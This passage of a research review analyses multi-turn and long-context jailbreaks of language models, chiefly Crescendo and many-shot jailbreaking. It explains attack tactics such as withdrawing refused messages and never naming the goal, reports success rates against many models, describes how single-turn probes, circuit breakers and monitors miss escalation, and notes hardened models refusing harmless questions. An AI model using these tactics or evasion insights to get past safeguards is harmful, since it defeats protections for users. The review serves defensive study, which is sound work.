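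These are the company's own figures, and they are hard to interpret. The May announcement gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The simulated conversations are scored by the share of assistant messages that comply with policy, so a conversation with one dangerous reply among 50 still scores 98%. None of the published figures shows how the failure rate changes from the fifth turn to the hundredth, which a provider would need to know to set a limit on turns.

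The tests also focus more on people in distress than on deliberate attackers. The GPT-5.5 Instant system card includes separate tests with multi-turn jailbreaks, on which the model did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI calls that result directional rather than definitive because it is still changing the test.

### Possible causes

One explanation is that developers do most safety training on short texts, so a harmful request inside a very long prompt looks unlike anything the model learned to refuse. Consistent with this, of the eight open-weight models that Lu and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B had the second-highest safety rate without documents but the seventh-highest with them. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training on short sequences may also explain why agents do worse at ordinary tasks. Neither group tested the idea directly, which would require training one copy of a model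 with long examples of refusal and another without, then comparing them.

A second explanation is that a long prompt spreads the model's attention too thinly. A standard attention head's weights on earlier tokens add up to one, so each extra token competes with the harmful request for attention. But none of these studies measured whether this weakens refusal, and Kim and colleagues list an analysis of attention weights as future work. Simple dilution would also produce a gradual change with length, and it doesn't explain the sudden rebound near the limit or the agents that refused more.

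The model may also stop following early instructions. The evidence for this is better, though it concerns ordinary tasks rather than refusal. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the researcher Philippe Laban and his team compared how models performed when they received a task in one prompt and when they received the same information over several messages. Performance fell by up to 33% in recent models when the information was spread out, compared with 39% in earlier ones. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, from November 2026, lists forgotten instructions in long conversations as a continuing weakness of GPT-6, but its example is a single user's complaint.

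A model becomes less safe if it forgets the safety rules in its system prompt. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, however, the opening instruction was a jailbreak, so a model that lost track of it might refuse more often. That could explain why attacks succeeded less often at intermediate context lengths, although the experiments did not test this.

The most direct evidence is of a general loss of competence that begins well before a model's context window is full. Hadeliya and colleagues measured this loss on harmless tasks, where refusal could not be the cause. It may also make refusal erratic, but it can't be the whole explanation when a model still carries out the harmful request well.

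### What a filter for repeated examples would miss

A filter that checks only for repeated harmful examples would not flag essays or meaningless prose, and training against the same pattern has the same gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the jailbreak instruction present, the set of 512 harmful examples produced a success rate of no more than 10% at any context length, while ordinary essays reached 44% at one intermediate length.

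However, each prompt in those experiments still contained a harmful request and an instruction to ignore safety rules. A filter can look for either one anywhere in the prompt, even if it appears only once. This is difficult because the filter is often a language model too and has to find one sentence in a very long text.

Splitting the task of judging replies among several models may help. In their tests, Lu and colleagues used one model to summarise the document, another to list the risks in the request and a third to reach a verdict. This arrangement agreed with the correct labels 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a single GPT-4o mini model. Without the summary, agreement fell to 90%.

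A monitor that reads only the model's reply avoids most of the filler in the prompt, but it may misjudge legitimate work. Lu and colleagues give the example of a reply that repeats cyberattack methods from a document to explain how to defend against them. The reply is safe in context, but the monitor could easily flag it without that context.

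## How Crescendo uses the model's own replies

In Crescendo, the target model writes much of the text that weakens its refusal, by answering questions that look acceptable when the user asks them, whereas the attacker supplies that text in a many-shot prompt or a padded document. Defenders need to know how much the attack depends on the model's answers and how much on the user's wording, because filters on user messages, filters on replies and changes in training each address a different part of the attack.

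### The steps of an attack

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method. It is the research paper behind the Microsoft article discussed earlier, and was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Each step of the escalation refers back to the model's last reply, so the attacker rarely has to name the harmful goal. If the model refuses, the attacker withdraws the message and tries another, either by editing the sent message, where the chat product allows it, or by starting a new conversation.

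Withdrawing a refused message matters because a refusal left in the context makes another refusal more likely. Editing the message removes the refused exchange from the model's context, but the provider's servers have already received it, so a monitor could still count the refusals.

Russinovich and colleagues also built an automated version in which GPT-4 writes each message after reading the target's latest reply. To test how much the attack relies on withdrawing refused messages, they ran it against GPT-4 without allowing withdrawals. The attack still succeeded in every run on a task that called for political misinformation, but a task that called for an extremist manifesto became much harder. Longer conversations made up for some of the loss. A chat product that kept refused messages in the conversation would therefore hinder some attacks but not others.

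### Removing turns from one conversation

Russinovich and colleagues analyzed a successful three-message conversation with Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, to find out what each turn contributed. The goal was a mild one, to get the model to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The user first asked about the history of swearing, then about the history of that word, and finally requested the paragraph, using a pronoun in place of the word.

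Llama 2 tended to begin refusals with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two opening words to measure failure and success.

| Earlier turns in the conversation | Request | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing | History of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word | Paragraph, with a pronoun for the word | 17.3% |
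| Both histories | Paragraph, with a pronoun for the word | 99.9% |
| Both histories | Paragraph, with the word identified | under 1% |

The third and fourth rows show how strongly context can affect a reply. The request is the same in both, but with one more harmless turn at the start, it goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. Examining the request alone could not distinguish the two cases.

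The last row is more surprising because the request still failed almost every time when it identified the word, even with both earlier turns in place. The accumulated context let the user make a request that did not trigger a refusal, but it did not turn off refusal in general. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, the final request is openly harmful.

Russinovich and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that building on text the model has generated helps. But the successful request also lacked an expression that Llama 2 had probably learned to refuse, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Removing the first turn may also have changed the model's answer to the second, so the missing question may not be the only cause of the fall to 17.3%.

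They then cut the model's last reply before the final request to its first sentence and restored the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose with each restored sentence. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still reached 100% without it, and removing other influential sentences gave similar results. The exception to the rise was a sentence in which the model noted that the word was controversial, so caveats in a model's answers may offer a little protection later in the conversation. Some defences add a similar reminder to every user message, which made Crescendo less successful on several of the harder tasks but barely affected some others.

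Like the earlier swear-word experiment on Llama 2, this one tests a single old model with a mild goal, and it analyzes only one conversation. It shows that a turn can matter a great deal, but not how often one does. The first word of a reply is also a rough measure of success.

### Success rates on models from 2023 and 2024

The main test used the automated attack on 50 AdvBench tasks, with ten attempts at each. An attempt was a conversation of up to ten rounds, and it counted as a success if the judge accepted at least one reply.

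| Target | Crescendo, per attempt | Crescendo, per goal | Many-shot, per attempt | Many-shot, per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 98% | 37.0% | 86% |
| Gemini Pro | 82.6% | 100% | 35.4% | 88% |

For ten independent attempts on GPT-4, the earlier formula predicts that Crescendo would succeed at least once on nearly 100% of tasks and many-shot jailbreaking on 99%. Many-shot jailbreaking actually succeeded on 86%, so its successes must have been concentrated on the easier tasks. Crescendo's successes were spread more widely, and it failed all ten attempts on only one task.

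The comparison is somewhat unfair to many-shot jailbreaking. Russinovich and colleagues had no access to the original code or to the private model that Anil and colleagues used to write examples, so they took examples from a public dataset. They also cut the number of examples from 128 to 100 to fit GPT-4's limits. GPT-4 wrote the attacks, graded the results and was one of the two targets, which weakens the judging. Besides using the second judge, the researchers reviewed the highest-scoring outputs by hand.

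Another test on 100 HarmBench tasks produced similar results. Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in 63.2% of attempts and on 91% of tasks, compared with 38.9% and 70% for many-shot jailbreaking. When the researchers ran Crescendo by hand, with at most four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of system and task.

The attack could usually succeed in a few turns. On a separate set of 15 tasks and five models, Russinovich and colleagues recorded the fewest turns the automated version needed to succeed. It needed fewer than five in 66 of the 75 combinations and never succeeded in three. These counts come from the fastest of ten runs, so a typical conversation would have been longer. In 13 combinations a single message was enough, so accumulated context played no part in those successes. Most of them involved misinformation, which was evidently easy to elicit.

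Model size made little difference to Crescendo's success in the one comparison available. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 resisted the same two tasks, and Crescendo's success rates on the other tasks were very similar for both. Many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, needed fewer examples on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family.

### What changes inside the model

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how a Crescendo conversation affects the model's internal activations. The paper studies two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. One had ordinary safety training, and the other also had circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful output while the model is producing it.

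Circuit breakers come from fine-tuning on two sets of examples. For harmful examples, training penalises any similarity between the new model's representation of the text and the original model's:

penalty = max(0, cos(*R*, *R*′))

*R* is the original representation, *R*′ is the new one, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The penalty reaches zero when the representations are at right angles. The new model then no longer processes harmful text in the way that let the original model write it, and it often produces gibberish. A second penalty keeps the new model's representations of harmless text close to the original ones.

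Circuit breakers work well against single-turn attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite tests by the defence's developers in which attacks not used in training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. But automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the model with circuit breakers and 64.2% without them. These figures cover ten harmful goals with 20 attempts each, so part of the ten-point difference could be chance. The rates for individual goals are not multiples of 5%, which suggests that the researchers left some attempts out of the count. They also found that the automated judge did not always agree with their definition of success.

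For the internal analysis, they therefore carried out five attacks by hand and checked the results themselves. The analysis had three steps:

1. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads internal representations, on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples. Each example was a single prompt and its response. On examples held back from training, the probes for the two models were at least 99.7% accurate.
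2. They took the harmful reply at the end of each Crescendo conversation and kept its wording fixed.
3. They gave the model that reply with different amounts of the preceding conversation, and measured the share of its tokens that the probe classified as harmful.

The share usually fell sharply when the researchers added just one earlier turn, and it tended to keep falling as they added more. One of the five conversations, about illegal changes to a firearm, did not show the sharp first drop. With the full conversation, the harmful replies looked more like the harmless training examples than like the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share rose again.

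This helps explain why a defence trained on single turns can fail against Crescendo. Circuit breakers depend on the model representing harmful text in a recognisable way. If a harmless conversation shifts that representation, the defence may not activate, even though the words in the reply are the same. A monitor that reads the model's internal representations would have the same weakness if it were trained only on single-turn examples.

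Adding more of the conversation made the probe rate the harmful reply as more harmless. A monitor needs the earlier turns to detect escalation, but if it was trained only on isolated examples, those turns may make it less likely to detect the harmful answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test separate monitoring models, so this is a risk to check for but has not been established.

The probe may instead have been responding to something other than harm. It was trained on short, single-turn examples, and any long conversation might have moved the representations away from those. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. One could test for it by placing an unrelated harmless conversation before the same reply. Even if this explains the probe's failure, the failure is still a warning to anyone planning to use a similar probe as a defence.

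### How much the model's own replies matter

Russinovich and colleagues suggest that models pay particular attention to text they generated themselves. Two further experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who include two of the three Crescendo researchers, only partly support this idea.

In the first, they put the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the labels marking some of the text as the assistant's. The probe's results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. Labelling text as the two models' own apparently had no special effect on them. This version makes little sense as a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies.

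The second experiment left the labels in place but prevented the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier ones. In some conversations the probe then classified more of the final reply as harmful, which suggests that the earlier replies had helped make it appear less harmful. In others the change was much smaller, and the effect seemed to come mostly from the user's messages.

A transfer test in the original Crescendo paper also gave mixed results. Russinovich and colleagues sent GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the unchanged user messages from successful attacks on other models. Some of these messages referred to text that the new target had never written. On one political misinformation task, at least 90% of attempts still succeeded against both models. On two other tasks, an extremist manifesto and a sexually explicit story, the success rate fell almost to zero.

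Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) studied other multi-turn attacks in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* and found that replaying about half of the attacker's messages in a new conversation was usually enough to reach the same point.

The model's replies matter for some goals and very little for others. When they matter, it is because of their content, since the assistant label made almost no difference. The more consistent feature of Crescendo is that the user's messages avoid stating the harmful goal. In the swear-word test, stating the goal was enough to bring back the refusal. This favours defences that try to infer the goal from the conversation, though doing so is much harder than searching a message for forbidden content.

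### People attacking over several turns

Automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. The goals were 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Up to three testers could try each goal, for up to 30 minutes each. Human reviewers checked the successes, and GPT-4o then rejected some they had accepted, so the totals are somewhat conservative.

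| Defence | How it works | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful representations | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | Trains the model while disturbing its internal activations | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | Trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | Commercial system that can end a conversation when it detects harm | 70.4% | 0% (developer's own tests) |

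All of these rates are per goal. Li and colleagues state in their summary that the human attacks had a success rate above 70%, which is true for three of the four defences. The successful conversations from these tests, and from a smaller test on biosecurity questions, make up the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset. It contains 537 conversations and 2,912 user messages, an average of 5.4 messages per conversation.

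The results show that a defence can do very well on automated tests and still fail against people, but they are weaker evidence about Crescendo. Li and colleagues list seven tactics, and only one, a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request, closely resembles Crescendo. The others include disguising the request with symbols and placing it in a fictional setting. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but no group of testers was limited to a single turn, so the experiment can't show how much the extra turns helped and how much was due to human ingenuity. The automated attacks used one turn each, and two of the six also had access to the models' internals.

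*MultiBreak* (2026), a newer benchmark, more directly compares conversations with single adversarial prompts written for the same harmful goals. It reports that the conversations exposed more vulnerability, and that individually harmless messages could together form an effective attack. The single prompts all came from one automated method, so a stronger method might narrow the gap.

The testers' comments to Li and colleagues also help explain why Crescendo withdraws refused messages. With latent adversarial training, testers found it very hard to make progress once the model had refused. With circuit breakers, one gibberish answer spoiled the rest of the conversation, and testers had to go back to an earlier point or start again. DeRTa was easier to persuade after a refusal, and attacks on it had the highest success rate of the four defences. Several testers complained that the hardened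 models also rejected harmless questions, and one said they would look for another product if they had to use any of them.

These are results for 2024 defences on a small 2024 model, without the separate input and output filters that a commercial service might add.

### Success rates on newer models

The most recent broad test of Crescendo itself is *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, May 2026), which ran it against 21 models, using 159 HarmBench goals and a fixed budget. The study also ran X-Teaming, an automated attack in which several models plan the conversation and revise it as they go. The table gives success rates per goal for ten of the models.

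| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% |

Crescendo's success rate fell from 79% on GPT-4o (2024) to 25% on GPT-5 (2025). Other developers' newer models remained much more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues caution that results for commercial models may reflect the whole service, including its filters and monitors, so the lower rates may not come from better refusal training.

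They also measured how much the test conditions affect success rates. X-Teaming succeeded on 57% of goals against GPT-5 with its original budget of up to 50 exchanges, but on only 32% when they allowed ten exchanges and no restarts. Crescendo stayed at about 25% in both cases. Stricter judging also lowered the rates. When three judges all had to agree, Crescendo's rate against GPT-5 fell from 24% to 19%, while that of a related attack called Foot-in-the-Door fell from 71% to 12%. A high rate in a paper about a new attack may therefore result more from a lenient judge than from the attack.

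Wei and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, but not with Crescendo. They used X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, which approaches a harmful goal through people or things connected with it. Each conversation had at most five turns, the goals were again 159 behaviours from HarmBench, and GPT-4o was the judge. These are the starting success rates they list, before any attempt to continue failed attacks:

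| Target | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 13.8% | 8.2% |

The four models from 2026 were harder to jailbreak than the two older ones, but their results varied widely. X-Teaming succeeded on 22 of the 159 goals against GPT-5.6 Luna and on 74 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even 22 successes are a serious weakness if an attacker needs only one of those goals. The tests did not include any Claude model or the leading model from either OpenAI or Google.

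A model can resist one multi-turn attack and remain vulnerable to another. In the May results, X-Teaming succeeded on almost no goals against Claude Haiku 4.5, while Crescendo succeeded on more than a fifth. The X-Teaming column therefore can't serve as an estimate for Crescendo, and a low rate there for GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't show whether it resists Crescendo.

Developers also run their own multi-turn misuse tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model's multi-turn behaviour is in line with Claude Opus 4.8's. On a new set of multi-turn conversations about election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than its predecessor. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, it handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt than through the API without a system prompt. A business that uses the API without adding safety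 instructions may therefore be running a less cautious version of the model than Claude.ai does. In OpenAI's tests, as noted earlier, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on multi-turn jailbreaks.

Anthropic rates Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in multi-turn tests, but the newer model tends to raise concerns earlier in the conversation about where a request is heading. This matters for Crescendo because an attacker who relies on leaving the goal unstated then has to explain it or withdraw the message, and the model has written less material for the next request to build on.

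## What limits on length and turns prevent

In 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely is to shorten the context window, but they preferred defences that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. Based on published figures, the window would probably have to be far too short for any useful product.

### How many examples fit in a window

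Russinovich and colleagues wanted to compare Crescendo with many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4. Their prompt with 128 shots came to about 33,000 tokens, too many for the version of the model with an 8,000-token window. That is about 258 tokens per shot, or slightly less without the final request.

The length of a shot varies between studies. If Anil and colleagues' 205-shot prompts were the ones that ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, each shot took about 340 tokens. Kim and colleagues filled 128,000 tokens with either 128 long examples of 1,000 tokens each or 2,048 short ones of about 63. The table shows how many shots of each size fit in a window if no room is left for the reply.

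| Context window, in tokens | Shots of 258 tokens | Shots of 1,000 tokens | Shots of about 63 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 31 | 8 | 128 |
| 33,000 | 128 | 33 | 528 |
| 200,000 | 775 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3,900 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

By this estimate, an 8,000-token window would have weakened the attack on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, without preventing it. At 32 shots, which would roughly fill that window, between 4% and 18% of attempts produced a harmful answer, depending on the topic. At an 18% success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The rates were at or near zero only at four shots, which take about 1,000 tokens, or 600 to 800 English words.

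The 4,000-token context windows of early 2023 held about 15 average-sized shots. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers in 0% to 6% of attempts at 16 shots. This fits Anil and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary safety training works against short versions of the attack but fails against long ones.

A million-token window holds about 15 times as many shots as the longest prompt tested in "Many-shot Jailbreaking". The power law predicts that the extra shots would keep helping the attacker, but a curve that stops at 256 shots on a 2023 model is not a reliable basis for estimating the success rate on a 2026 model. The difference in size shows only that today's context windows no longer restrict the attack.

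### Why a fixed cap loses its value

A length cap limits the number of tokens, but a many-shot attack depends at least partly on the number of examples. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Kim and colleagues found short examples far more effective against Llama 3.1 70B than medium-length ones, so a cap that looks safe with examples of one length can fail with examples of another.

Yes-or-no questions make even shorter examples. Anil and colleagues report that about 128 shots were enough to bring out the unwanted personality traits in all five models. If those included Llama 2 70B, which had a 4,096-token window, each example averaged no more than 32 tokens. A harmful request that needs a long answer probably requires longer examples, so a cap on context length protects better against detailed instructions than against unwanted personality traits.

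The second weakness is that combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak can lower the intercept, which exponentially reduces the length the attack needs. In the invented power-law example, where *α* is 0.5, halving *C* cuts the number of shots to a quarter, so an attack that needed 128 shots and 33,000 tokens would need 32 shots and about 8,300 tokens.

Some combinations help less. One that Anil and colleagues tried raised the share of harmful answers at every prompt length. Another greatly increased the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but had much less effect on longer prompts. A provider that sets a cap by testing only the plain attack would still overestimate its safety margin.

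A length cap in the chat product alone would also fail to stop plain many-shot jailbreaking, which needs API access. The cap would have to apply to developers, who are the customers most likely to send long inputs for good reasons.

### Bing Chat's limit of five turns

Microsoft tried a strict cap on turns in February 2023, shortly after it launched a chat version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone".

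Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that very long sessions can confuse the underlying model. At the end of each session, users had to clear the context and start a new topic.

Microsoft's data suggested that few people would notice the change, since the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The change still met a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. A week later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and said it intended to bring back longer chats.

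Microsoft later raised Bing Chat's limits to 15 turns per session and 150 per day, then to 20 and 200 by 25 March (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023). Microsoft vice president Michael Schechter confirmed the last increase on Twitter, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), which describes the product's safeguards, presents the cap as a remedy for "conversational drift", meaning repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone replies in very long sessions, and not as a defence against jailbreaks. For harmful content and misuse, it lists classifiers and standing instructions to the model. Bing's history therefore shows how users react to a tight limit, but not how well such a limit stops an attacker.

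The Crescendo experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 give a rough idea of that. From the fewest turns that the automated attack needed in each of the 75 combinations of task and model, one can count how many would still have succeeded under different caps:

| Most turns allowed | Combinations in which the attack still succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 3 | 62 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 10 | 72 |

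A five-turn cap would have prevented only five of the 72 successes, and Bing's later limit of 20 turns would have prevented none. Two turns were enough in more than half of the combinations. These counts come from the fastest of ten runs, so a cap would have stopped a larger share of individual attempts. But the automated attacker was not trying to finish quickly, and one that knew about the cap could have used fewer turns.

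When Russinovich and colleagues allowed Crescendo 20 rounds instead of ten against GPT-4, success rates rose markedly on two difficult tasks out of 15. A cap on turns may therefore protect topics that are already hard to jailbreak but do almost nothing for the rest.

More recent results also suggest that a cap on turns would be of little use. In October 2026 tests by Wei and colleagues, X-Teaming succeeded within five turns on 14% to 47% of goals against the four models from 2026.

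A daily limit instead restricts the number of attempts. Each version of Microsoft's rules allowed ten full-length sessions a day. An attacker who needs five turns per attempt gets ten attempts with 50 turns a day and 40 attempts with 200. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a day rises from 40% to 87%. The limit is also less restrictive if withdrawn messages don't count towards it, since Crescendo relies on rephrasing messages that the model refuses.

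### How much of the conversation an attack needs

The length of an attack shows how many turns the attacker used, which may be more than the model needed to see. Wei and colleagues measure the second quantity with what they call the effective horizon: the smallest number of the latest attacker messages that, replayed in a new conversation, reaches the same point as the full attack. They find it as follows:

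1. Choose a turn *j* in an attack and record *v*, the score a judge gave the attack's progress at that turn.
2. Remove the earliest attacker messages and keep the last *k* unchanged.
3. Send those *k* messages in a new conversation, where the model writes new replies.
4. Find the smallest *k* for which the new score is at least *v* − *ε*, where *ε* is a small tolerance.

Dividing that *k* by *j* gives the effective-horizon ratio. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed all its messages, and a ratio of 0.4 in a five-turn attack means the last two were enough.

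The main experiment tested two automated attacks on models from 2024. X-Teaming was used against Llama 3.3 70B, and TROJail, which uses a specially trained attacker model, was used against Llama 3.1 8B. Each attack had up to five turns for each of 200 harmful requests. In successful attacks of three or more turns, about 50 to 60% of the attacker's messages were enough on average.

Few of the successful X-Teaming attacks in that sample used all five turns, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,500 requests. They obtained 111 successful five-turn attacks with an average ratio of 0.51, or between two and three of the five messages.

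For two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. Each attack's ratio can only be 0.5 or 1, so these averages mean that 54% and 64% of the attacks, respectively, worked with the final message alone, though the first turn may still have helped the attacker.

Wei and colleagues stress that the removed turns may have been necessary to discover the later ones. An automated attacker reads each reply before choosing its next message, so it might never have found the last two messages without the first three. A turn cap could therefore hinder someone searching for a new attack more than someone replaying a known one. For some tasks, though, replaying messages from Crescendo attacks on other models almost never worked.

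The ratio may also be somewhat too low. A model's replies vary from run to run, and the method takes the shortest replay that reaches the target score, so each extra length tested gives a weak attack another chance to succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get more robust estimates, and note that the result depends on the judge and the tolerance.

They did not measure Crescendo, which may need more of its history because its messages refer to the model's earlier answers. The swear-word conversation with Llama 2 70B probably needed all three of its messages, but three is still so few that the difference hardly helps anyone setting a cap.

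### More context or more attempts

A conversation gives an attacker more text to build on, but also more chances to succeed. If every message had a 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer regardless of the earlier turns, a ten-turn conversation would produce at least one harmful answer about 40% of the time. Ten separate one-message conversations would succeed just as often. On this view, much of the apparent power of multi-turn attacks comes from repeated attempts, and single-turn attackers need the same number of attempts for a fair comparison.

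Zhang and colleagues found that some attacks lost much of their advantage when every attack had the same limits on turns, retries and restarts. They concluded that success rates partly measure how much searching the attacker can do. They also found that sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could match more elaborate methods that varied the strategy. The two-turn attacks that needed only their last message also fit this explanation.

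However, repeated attempts can't fully explain the advantage of conversations over single prompts, which appeared in *MultiBreak* with only one attempt at each. The benchmark's six-turn conversations also raised success rates in the harm categories where single prompts had done worst. But a six-turn conversation may still contain several opportunities for a harmful reply, so allowing only one attempt doesn't completely remove the advantage of repeated tries.

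The swear-word experiment avoids the problem because Russinovich and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model, without retries. Context itself had a large effect, at least in that one conversation.

Against GPT-5, a tighter budget reduced X-Teaming's successes by almost half but barely affected Crescendo's. Limits on attempts would therefore help against X-Teaming, but a provider facing Crescendo has to address what happens within a short conversation.

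### Dropping or summarising old turns

A provider can also let a conversation continue but shorten the version the model reads. This may remove the text an attacker has built up, along with text that helped keep the model safe.

| Method | What the model no longer sees | What it still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Everything before the most recent turns | Recent turns, word for word |
| Summary of old turns | The original wording, and anything the summary omits | The summary and the latest exchange |
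| Fresh session | The whole conversation | The system prompt and the new message |

Bing limited context by sending the model only "recent conversation history" with each message, according to Microsoft, and by clearing the context between sessions.

Agents now commonly summarise their history, which developers call compaction, because they produce far more text than people do. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction usually starts when the history reaches a developer-chosen fraction of the model's token limit. With a million-token limit and a fraction of 0.8, the system would summarise the history at 800,000 tokens and use the summary in its place from then on.

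These measures do little against many-shot jailbreaking, because the whole attack arrives in one new message. A sliding window that keeps recent turns will keep that message, unless it also limits message length. Compaction applies to older text, so it may happen only after the model has answered.

Crescendo conversations are usually too short to trigger compaction. Five turns of 600 tokens each total 3,000 tokens, while *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites developers who start compaction at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, which is early by current standards. A sliding window would also have to be extremely narrow to have an effect. A three-turn window would contain all the messages that an average five-turn attack needed in the effective-horizon tests. It would also keep replies that the model wrote while earlier turns were still visible, so some of the influence of those turns would remain.

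A new session removes all the context the attacker has built up, but the attacker can then replay whatever worked before. The defence therefore depends on linking one session to the next.

### Safety instructions that disappear

*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal agents, notes that discarding old text predictably removes instructions from early in a session while keeping recent but unimportant material. Summaries can preserve the instructions, but errors in them accumulate without warning, and the agent can't correct them once the original history is gone. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), each new summary builds on the previous one, so a rule missing from the first will probably be missing from the next.

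Chen measured how often this leads an agent to break a rule. Each session gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, so the main result did not depend on a model's judgement. The main experiment had 1,323 sessions, covering nine rules and seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini.

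No model broke a rule when the full history was in its context. After one round of compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Without any rule, the models carried out the forbidden action 47% of the time. Compaction therefore removed much of the rule's effect on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the forbidden action more often after compaction than with no rule.

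Several further tests suggest that the missing rule caused the violations:

- When a judge found that the rule had survived in the summary, the violation rate was 0%. When the rule was missing, it was 38%.
- GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, it did so 60% of the time, and restoring the rule brought the rate back to 0%.
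- The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's.
- Cutting the summary from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%.

In a smaller test with three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. It increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's instruction, by 45 points for stored memory and by 33 points for a tool's output.

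The type of rule also mattered. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. Models refuse many requests to violate general norms because of their training, which compaction leaves intact. Chen's results therefore give more reason to worry about rules written for a particular deployment than about a model's basic refusals.

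They also don't show how compaction affects a jailbreak in progress, since the final requests were ordinary office tasks. Compaction could help the attacker. A refusal left in the context makes another refusal more likely, but a summary written to continue the task may omit the refusal and keep the information the attacker has already obtained.

Developers can preserve important instructions fairly easily if they know in advance which ones matter. The software in *CompAct-Bench* (2026) keeps the system prompt and the task instruction word for word and compresses only the later history. Chen tested a similar approach that copies the rule back into the context after every compaction. It used about 47 tokens and returned violations to 0% for all seven models, though Chen reports that simple versions still fail in some cases.

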